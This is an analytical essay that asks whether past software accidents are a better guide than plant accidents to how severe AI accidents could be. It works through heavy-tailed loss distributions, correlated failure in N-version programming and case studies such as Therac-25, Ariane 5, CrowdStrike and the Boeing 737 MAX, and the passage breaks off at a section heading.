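# Software accidents and fleet-wide failures as a guide to how severe AI accidents could be

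## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

A software accident is an event in which an error in a computer program, rather than a worn or broken part, injures people or costs them money. Every copy of a program version has the same errors, so a failure that affects one user can affect everyone else running that version, sometimes within minutes. Nuclear and chemical plants, by contrast, mostly fail one at a time. People estimating how bad accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) could be have often used these plants as a guide, but AI systems are software, and many are copies of one another. Are past software accidents therefore a better guide to severe AI accidents than past plant accidents?

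Data on losses from AI are still scarce, so forecasters borrow a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to a future one to supply its base rate. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a statistical method for doing this. Its worked example is a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods. With probability 1 − ε, the robot's picking time follows the known curve for older, non-AI machinery; with the small remaining probability ε, it follows a second curve that allows for extreme failures. The analyst recalibrates the model as data on the real robot arrive. This approach is sensible within limits, but expert judgement sets both ε and the shape of the second curve. The borrowed data therefore describe only ordinary performance, and the estimate of extreme failures, which matters most, rests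 on opinion. A better reference class might supply some evidence for that estimate.

Software accidents are a possible guide to the severity of AI accidents because of how companies build and sell AI. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably run on a small number of similar models, with the same weaknesses. A fleet here means all the systems that run the same software or AI model, whoever owns them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that in a fleet of agents running one model, mishaps peculiar to single agents average out as the fleet grows, much as an insurer's claims do, but a bad model update affects every agent at once and does not average out, however large the fleet. The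 proof takes such common shocks as given, so estimates of how often they happen and how much damage each one does have to come from accident records.

### Severity and its tail

Severity means the size of the harm in one event, in deaths or in money. It is always worth saying which, since a software failure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and hurt nobody. The tail of a severity distribution describes the rare, largest events. A tail can be called "heavy" either in comparison with another tail or because it meets a mathematical condition, as the actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains. A common condition, which *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) sets out for bank losses, is that the tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution.

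Suppose one accident in ten costs more than $10 million. If losses follow an exponential curve, which has a thin tail, each additional $10 million makes a loss that large ten times rarer. If they follow a power law, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(-a), so each doubling of the loss makes a loss that large rarer by the same factor, 2^a. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

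| Severity curve | 1 accident in 10 costs more than | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Power law, a = 2 | $10 million | $32 million | $100 million |
| Power law, a = 0.7 | $10 million | $270 million | $7.2 billion |

The three rows are hard to tell apart after only ten accidents. The gap between them widens with more accidents, and at a = 0.7 it keeps growing indefinitely. At that exponent, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to the average as the one before. The sum has no limit, so the mean is infinite, as it is whenever a is 1 or less. (Between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite; above 2, both are finite.) Real losses are limited by how much property can be destroyed and how many people can be harmed. Even so, with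 an exponent this low, the average of past losses is a poor forecast, because the next record accident may cause more loss than all the earlier ones put together.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) is the source of the 0.7 exponent. It divided the financial losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011 into five periods of 25 events, and found exponents clustering around 0.7 for losses above $30 million. Safety analysis of the same industry predicts a much milder distribution, with a finite mean and variance. That discrepancy is a good reason to consult accident records and not just engineering models. But the result also complicates the software comparison. Separate plants, failing one at a time, already produce a tail with no finite mean, so a heavy tail does not require that copies fail together. Anyone who expects AI accidents to have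 a heavier tail than nuclear ones has to show an exponent below 0.7.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) calls the severity of a language model's errors "heavy-tailed" when the curve falls more slowly than an exponential. Of the 21 open-weight models it studied (models whose parameters anyone can download), 17 met that test, and a clean power law was the best fit for none of them. The study also grades severity on a scale with eight levels above zero, and a scale with a maximum cannot show a power law continuing without limit. A heavy tail in this sense may be far milder than what the bottom row of the table describes.

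### What a loss is made of

Software failures need a further piece of bookkeeping that plant accidents mostly do without. A latent fault is an error already present in the software that does no harm until particular conditions arise. The trigger is the input, date, load or configuration change that makes it act. As the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains, the software error that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight had flown harmlessly on the earlier Ariane 4, whose trajectory never supplied the trigger. The footprint is the number of systems a given fault can reach. With these terms the loss in one event breaks down as follows:

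loss = footprint × share of systems that actually fail × harm per failure

For an accident at a single plant, the first two factors are both 1, so the total harm equals the third factor, harm per failure. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal about harm per failure from the nuclear record, but almost nothing about the other two factors.

The outage of 19 July 2024 illustrates all three factors. CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, sent out a configuration update that crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the fault could reach Windows machines with version 7.11 or later of the company's sensor, the program it installs on each computer. Of these, the machines at risk were those that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC and received the update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike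 outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. This number is the product of the first two factors.

Harm per failure is harder to estimate. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimates direct losses at the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so its total is far below the worldwide loss. The estimated loss averages $44 million per company and ranges from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Some of that difference may come from how many machines crashed, which these figures do not separate out, but a good part presumably comes from what the machines were used for.

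Time enters the formula through both the number of failures and the harm per failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which limited the number of failures because computers that came online later were unaffected. The withdrawal didn't fix machines that had already crashed, and harm per failure kept growing while they were down. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

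Harm grew much faster at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that on 1 August 2012 the firm's automated order router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The eventual loss exceeded $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. A staged rollout reduces the footprint instead. It releases a change to a small share of systems first and to the rest only if no trouble appears, so fewer systems have the faulty version when somebody notices the problem.

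The formula assumes that harm per failure stays the same however many systems fail. Often it will not, because a passenger whose flight is cancelled, for example, can rebook with another airline only if that airline is still flying. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines put other aircraft on the routes or leased some, and travellers noticed little. The type made up about 3% of the mainline US fleet, according to BloombergQuint's *Boeing’s Grounded 737 Max*. The CrowdStrike update hit every airline in the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

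This is the worry behind the word monoculture, a state in which most systems in a domain depend on the same software, supplier or model. Whether a monoculture exists depends on which domain is considered. The 8.5 million devices in Microsoft's figure were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the monoculture appears when the domain is narrowed to the kinds of firms that owned them.

### Failing together, and failing one after another

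People who write about software disasters tend to treat the same famous cases as one kind of event, usually called common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way because they share a fault. Correlated failure is the wider term, for failures that occur together more often than independent ones would, whatever the reason. Both terms cover patterns that have quite different effects in the loss formula.

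The Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one as a backup. Both shut down for the same reason, about 0.05 seconds apart. An identical backup protects against parts that break at random, but the Inquiry Board found a design error, which both units shared. Both copies were in the same uncrewed rocket, and the damage was limited to that rocket.

The accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, were spread over a much longer period. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, at four of the eleven sites that had the machine. Every machine was at risk throughout, but an operator had to trigger the fault by chance, which happened at different hospitals at different times. Calling this "one latent fault" simplifies slightly, because the investigation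 traced the later overdoses to two different programming errors and could not determine the cause of the earlier ones.

The 737 MAX crashes were the same type of accident as the Therac-25's. Boeing had delivered 387 of the aircraft by the end of March 2019. Two of them crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the type after the second crash, when the wreckage suggested "the possibility of a shared cause" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). By its own account, the FAA then spent 20 months reviewing the automated flight control system. In accidents of this type, the share of systems that fail depends heavily on how soon someone connects one accident with the next.

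One CrowdStrike update disabled millions of systems in little over an hour, before most of their owners could have known that anything was wrong, so there was no chance to learn from one failure and prevent the next. The Knight Capital failure was also fast and also began with a faulty deployment of new code, but it happened inside one firm.

| Case | Pattern | Copies | Time span | Deaths | Money |
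|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Separate accidents across a fleet | 11 machines | 19 months | 3, one of them a patient already terminally ill | Out-of-court settlements |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Redundant units in one machine | 2 units in 1 rocket | 0.05 seconds | 0 | The rocket and its payload |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One change, one owner | One firm's order router | 45 minutes | 0 | More than $460 million |
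| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Separate accidents across a fleet | 387 aircraft | Under 5 months | 346 | Billions of dollars |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One change, many owners | 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | None reported by CrowdStrike or Microsoft | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500 without Microsoft) |

Only the last of the five rows is a simultaneous failure across many owners, and one case is thin support for the feature that makes software look like a better reference class than plants. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of software failures and their costs, adds more recent examples, the mid-2025 outages at Google Cloud and the internet company Cloudflare. But those were faults in a service that many customers rely on, not in copies that the customers ran themselves.

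Both cases in the table that killed people did so one accident at a time, over months, while the established harm from the sudden failures was financial. The CrowdStrike entry is less certain, because the outage hit about three quarters of the top healthcare organisations in the Fortune 500, and deaths from delayed treatment are hard to trace. An AI failure that was simultaneous, spread over many owners and deadly would therefore combine properties that no single row of the table has. That doesn't make it wrong to fear one, because five cases that became famous for being instructive can't show how rare the combination is.

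## Why backup copies of the same program fail together

Engineers protect a machine against broken parts by installing a spare. Suppose a guidance unit has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a flight. If two units fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same flight is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one unit's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. A shared design error violates that condition. If both units receive the input that triggers the error whenever one does, they fail together, and the chance of losing both is still one in a thousand, the same as for a single unit.

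Whether identical copies fail together depends largely on whether both receive the same trigger. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, cites operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. This arrangement withstood 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them required a particular internal state that the two machines did not reach together. Identical copies can therefore protect each other to some extent when their circumstances differ. The two guidance units on the Ariane 5 rocket lacked this protection because they were measuring the same flight.

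### Ariane 5 flight 501

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the failure began in a routine that aligned the guidance units' instruments before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running had let the launch crew restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

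The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after main engine ignition the number became too large to fit.

The programmers had foreseen this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within a target of 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or well short of causing an error. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal velocity variable. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so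 the tests of the units did not include it.

An overflow in a useless routine need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required a unit to report the failure, store a record of it and shut down its processor after any exception (an error that the computer detects while running a program). The backup unit shut down first, so when the active unit did the same, the rocket's main computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up 39 seconds after ignition.

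The shutdown rule makes sense for broken hardware. A unit with a damaged part may send wrong numbers, so it is better to shut it down and use the healthy one. The Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". But a design error triggered the rule in two physically sound units, and the rocket might have been better off if one had kept sending its best estimate. The Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to stop shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

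### Programs written separately

If identical copies share their errors, the obvious remedy is to have someone else write the backup. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most give. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

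*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. (Knight has no connection with Knight Capital. Leveson later co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation.) Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same errors from all of them. Then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs, and the experimenters compared their output with that of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

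Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that three or more would have failed together less than once in the million tests. This happened 704 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

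Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, so the students' backgrounds don't explain the shared failures. They didn't think the specification was to blame either, because it had been used in an earlier experiment and its ambiguities had been removed. One of the shared errors was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but both 0 and 180 degrees count. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

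### How difficulty makes failures coincide

People make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a formula. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult x is. Now pick two programs at random and give both the same x. The choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet in use gives

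P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the hardware engineers' p². The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so in this model two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. This is because when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program has to handle the same input.

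The size of the penalty can be surprising. In each row below, an average program fails on one input in a thousand.

| How difficulty is spread | Square of the mean | Variance | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every input, 1 program in 1,000 fails | 0.000001 | 0 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| On 1% of inputs, 1 program in 10 fails; on the rest, none | 0.000001 | 0.000099 | 1 time in 10,000 |
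| On 0.1% of inputs, every program fails; on the rest, none | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 1 time in 1,000 |

In the middle row, nine out of ten programs handle the hard inputs correctly, but the pair still fails a hundred times more often than it would if the programs failed independently. In the bottom row, the pair fails as often as two identical copies would, like those on Ariane 5, even though separate teams wrote the programs.

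Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. For one plausible but hypothetical spread of difficulty across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs instead of five to get the failure probability below one in a billion. If there are inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, adding programs can even increase the failure probability, because the majority is usually wrong on those inputs.

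The model explains why coincident failures happen but is little use for predicting them. Measuring θ for a new task would require commissioning a large number of programs for it, but a company that needs a backup commissions only one or two.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism of the 1986 experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson quote the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate and the students' working methods were too casual. They also said that UCLA's own, more disciplined experiment had given different results.

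The last objection would be the most damaging if it were right, but Knight and Leveson answered it well. The UCLA team had counted identical faults in the text of the programs and found few. But a voting system needs programs that don't fail on the same input, and quite different faults can make them do that. Knight and Leveson found no sign in the published papers that UCLA had tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group tested this on 20 programs from four universities and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected independence.

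On quality, they pointed out that their programs failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that had published a failure rate. On size, they fairly replied that UCLA's programs were small too, at around 1,300 lines, when the industry would call 50,000 medium-sized. This answer is weaker because it doesn't show that large programs behave like small ones. They also admitted that professionals might produce different results from students, but doubted that professionals would have fewer failures in common. Their most experienced programmer, with more than ten years of professional work, had written faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

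In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, whose programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Reusing the specification allows a direct comparison with the earlier experiment, but it also means that we can't tell from the new result whether this problem is unusually likely to produce shared mistakes.

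### What diversity still buys

Separately written programs are still useful. Knight and Leveson worked out how every possible trio of their 27 programs would have performed under a majority vote. On average, the trios failed on 0.004% of inputs, against 0.07% for single programs, so voting made the system nearly 20 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made it more than 600 times more reliable. These are averages, but a buyer gets one particular system, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that some of the trios were considerably worse than some of the single programs.

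Forcing the teams to work differently, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods, may give better results if what is hard for one team is easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). The covariance between the two teams' difficulties replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose that one method causes trouble only on a certain 1% of inputs and the other only on a different 1%. Programs written by the two methods then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. This is only a theoretical possibility, though, and using a different programming language would not stop a programmer from forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

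Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. The Ariane 5 failure gives some support to Boeing's view. A second team might have protected the conversion that failed, but it would have worked from the same specification, which left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception.

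The benefit is also very hard to measure in systems that must almost never fail. Regulators want catastrophic failures in an airliner's flight controls to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. By the usual statistical rule, showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of failure-free running, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at this level of reliability, and that the informal arguments for this assumption are too weak to substitute for an experiment.

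Forecasters have the same difficulty with fleets. If half of all hospitals ran one supplier's software and half ran another's, an error found in only one product would affect only half the hospitals. But multiplying the two products' failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail at once, possibly by a factor of a hundred or more, and so would also underestimate the chance of the largest losses.

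## One hidden fault in a whole fleet, one accident at a time

In many fleets with a shared fault, such as the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, the copies fail at different times, sometimes months apart, because the trigger is local. It may be a broken sensor on one aircraft or an operator who types unusually fast. The first accident looks like a one-off to the people involved, and harm accumulates until someone stops the fleet or corrects the fault.

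The length of such a series depends on how often one copy meets its trigger and has an accident (r), how many copies are in service (N), and how much time passes between the first accident and the correction (D). If the triggers strike independently,

expected further accidents = r × N × D

Suppose each copy has one accident per 1,000 years of use. A fleet of 100 copies has its first accident after ten years, on average, and a two-year delay in responding then adds 0.2 more. A fleet of 10,000 has its first accident after about five weeks and another 20 during the same delay. A larger fleet therefore gives earlier warning, but each month of delay leads to more accidents.

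D consists of the recognition delay, which lasts until someone identifies the shared fault, and the time people then take to act. Treating D as fixed makes sense if investigation, testing and paperwork take up most of it. But people sometimes see a pattern only after several accidents, and then D shrinks as accidents come faster. If three accidents were always enough to convince everyone, a series would end at about three, whatever the size of the fleet. This matters for the tail, because total harm grows with the fleet if D is fixed but has a rough ceiling if a set number of accidents ends the series.

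### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner explain that a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, which was a set of magnets to spread the beam for electron treatment, or a target and a cone-shaped filter for X-rays. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger. Firing this stronger beam with the turntable in any other position would give the patient a massive overdose. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this, but on the Therac-25 the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software.

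The first of the two known errors was in the data-entry routine. After the operator typed in the treatment mode, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but it cleared a flag too early and so checked only during the first of several short delays. If the operator changed "x" for X-ray to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the screen showed the corrected prescription and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

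This error killed two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine in two years without a serious accident. By March 1986 the machine's operator had become a fast typist. Because most treatments used X-rays, she sometimes typed "x" out of habit and went back to correct it. Her fast typing helped trigger the error, so r presumably rose as operators gained experience.

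After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction with another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how quickly he had to type.

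The second error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before firing, the program read a one-byte variable to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant no check was needed. To mark a check as necessary, the set-up routine added one to the variable on each pass, when setting it to any fixed nonzero number would have worked. A byte can't hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the position for aligning the patient with a light, where nothing spreads or absorbs the beam. The patient should have received 86 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

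According to one of AECL's managers, changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but nobody had installed them. As an interim fix, AECL had written to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL and the FDA then exchanged plans and criticisms for months while hospitals kept treating patients with the machine.

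### Why AECL did not believe the reports

AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justifying the figure. Engineers who start from such a low probability will look for another explanation when a patient complains of a burn.

After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer again couldn't reproduce the failure, but it suspected a faulty microswitch, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed a strange striped burn that December, the staff considered an overdose but rejected the idea, partly because of this claim. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. A wrong diagnosis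 can evidently delay recognition of a fault longer than having no diagnosis would, because people stop looking for it.

Hospitals also had little chance of connecting the accidents on their own. AECL told Yakima in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and the Tyler physicist remembered hearing much the same in March. AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study later found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

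The machine added to the confusion. In the first Tyler accident, it displayed a large underdose because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. It also stopped often for harmless reasons, up to 40 times a day at one clinic, so operators had learned to press a key and carry on.

The Therac-20 had the same data-entry error as the Therac-25, because AECL had reused some of the older machine's routines in the newer one. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there, Frank Borger, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. Their edits triggered the same fault that had killed patients in Texas, but the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the only damage was blown fuses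 and tripped breakers.

But the interlocks also hid the error. The blown fuses recorded how often the trigger occurred, and nobody recognized this until people had died on a machine without the interlocks.

Regulators told hospitals to stop routine treatment in February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose. By then, the 11 machines in service had given five more. The small fleet helped to hide the pattern. At the same rate, 1,000 machines would have given about 450 further overdoses in that time, or five a week, and someone would surely have noticed long before the 20 months were up.

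### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and if the pilots corrected it, MCAS could start again seconds later. Boeing had not told pilots about the function.

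Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

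Every MAX had the same design, but the trigger was a bad sensor reading on one aircraft. Ordinary hardware redundancy would have worked well here, and Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare the two sensors.

Boeing and the FAA recognized the fault quickly, unlike in the Therac-25 case. Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the symptoms, and Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, so most of the four and a half months between the first crash and the grounding passed after both organizations knew about the fault.

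### The estimate of 15 crashes

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to about 15 further fatal crashes over the life of a fleet it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The committee's staff headed their account of the analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The estimate clearly justified new software, but it was a poor guide to whether the aircraft should fly in the meantime.

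Most of those 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet, and they would fly for decades. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered fewer than 387 aircraft by then, so at that rate the chance of another crash in the next three months was about 1%. Anyone thinking this way could reasonably expect the new software to arrive before another crash.

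The aircraft's short record suggested a much higher risk. The MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and even if all 387 aircraft had been flying from the start, they would have accumulated only about 550 aircraft-years. One crash in that time implies about a 16% chance of another over the next three months. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, and analysts who start counting because of a crash will tend to overestimate the rate. But the gap between 1% and 16% should have worried anyone relying on the lower figure. If the lifetime average had been right, the chance of two or more crashes in the first 22 months would have been less than 1 in 300.

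The estimate's other weak point was its assumption that 99 of 100 crews would cope when MCAS misfired. The estimate is proportional to the share of crews that fail, so if ten in 100 failed instead of one, it would be 150 crashes. There was already some evidence about how crews would do. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. By December 2018, then, one of the two crews that had faced a misfire had coped, and by the following March it was one of three. These samples are tiny, but such results would be very surprising if the true figure were 99%. One of Boeing's own test pilots had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

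The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FAA's method in 2022 and recommended treating pilot behavior and the uncertainty in the estimates more systematically. Both changes would have helped in this case. A range that allowed for serious doubt about how the crews would behave would have run from 15 crashes to several hundred, and a regulator might have been less willing to accept that range for a few months than a single average.

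The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion, mostly compensation to airlines and extra production costs. The deaths came from crashes of two of the 387 aircraft, while the financial loss came mainly from grounding all 387 at once. So even when a shared fault kills people one accident at a time, the cost of dealing with it can fall on the whole fleet at once. Whether a record counts the two crashes as one event or two also affects any curve fitted to it.

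### Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive within about five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' preliminary findings, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces. By 5 November, AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) had identified the suspect unit as one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control its pitch and roll.

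Airbus looked for the cause instead of just replacing that one computer. *Single Event Upset*, by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, describes how Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but one. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle that had struck the computer and flipped a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) told airlines to act immediately. European regulators issued an emergency directive the same day, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before an aircraft's next passenger flight, because in the worst case an uncommanded movement might exceed what the structure could withstand.

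About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) had fewer than 100 left to modify.

| Fleet | First known accident | Time until someone identified the shared fault | Time until the fleet stopped or had to be corrected | Further accidents before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 3 June 1985 | 10 months | 20 months | 5 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | Less than 2 weeks | 4½ months | 1 |
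| Airbus A320 | 30 October 2025 | Less than 1 month | 1 month | None known |

This table may show some progress. Airbus and the regulators acted after a single accident in which nobody died, and they already had the example of the MAX. But they also had an easier problem. A recent software version, L104, had introduced the weakness, so most airlines could go back to the version before it. Boeing had no earlier MAX software without MCAS to return to, and AECL had built a machine that depended on its software for safety.

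The table also has a selection problem. Few people outside the industry hear about a fault that a company corrects after one harmless incident, and the A320 case became famous mainly because the fleet was so large. A forecaster who bases D on well-known disasters will probably overestimate it.

The A320's delay might be longer than the table shows. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline already knew of a fault that recurred across its fleet when control switched from one ELAC to another, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If they can prove this, people had warnings before 30 October, and the delay should be counted from an earlier date. The lawyers cite French investigators, who mentioned a switch between computers and not radiation. But the notice they seem to have in mind, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered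 N605JB operated by JetBlue*, passes on early information from the US and describes when the dive probably happened, not what caused it.

### What triggered the upset

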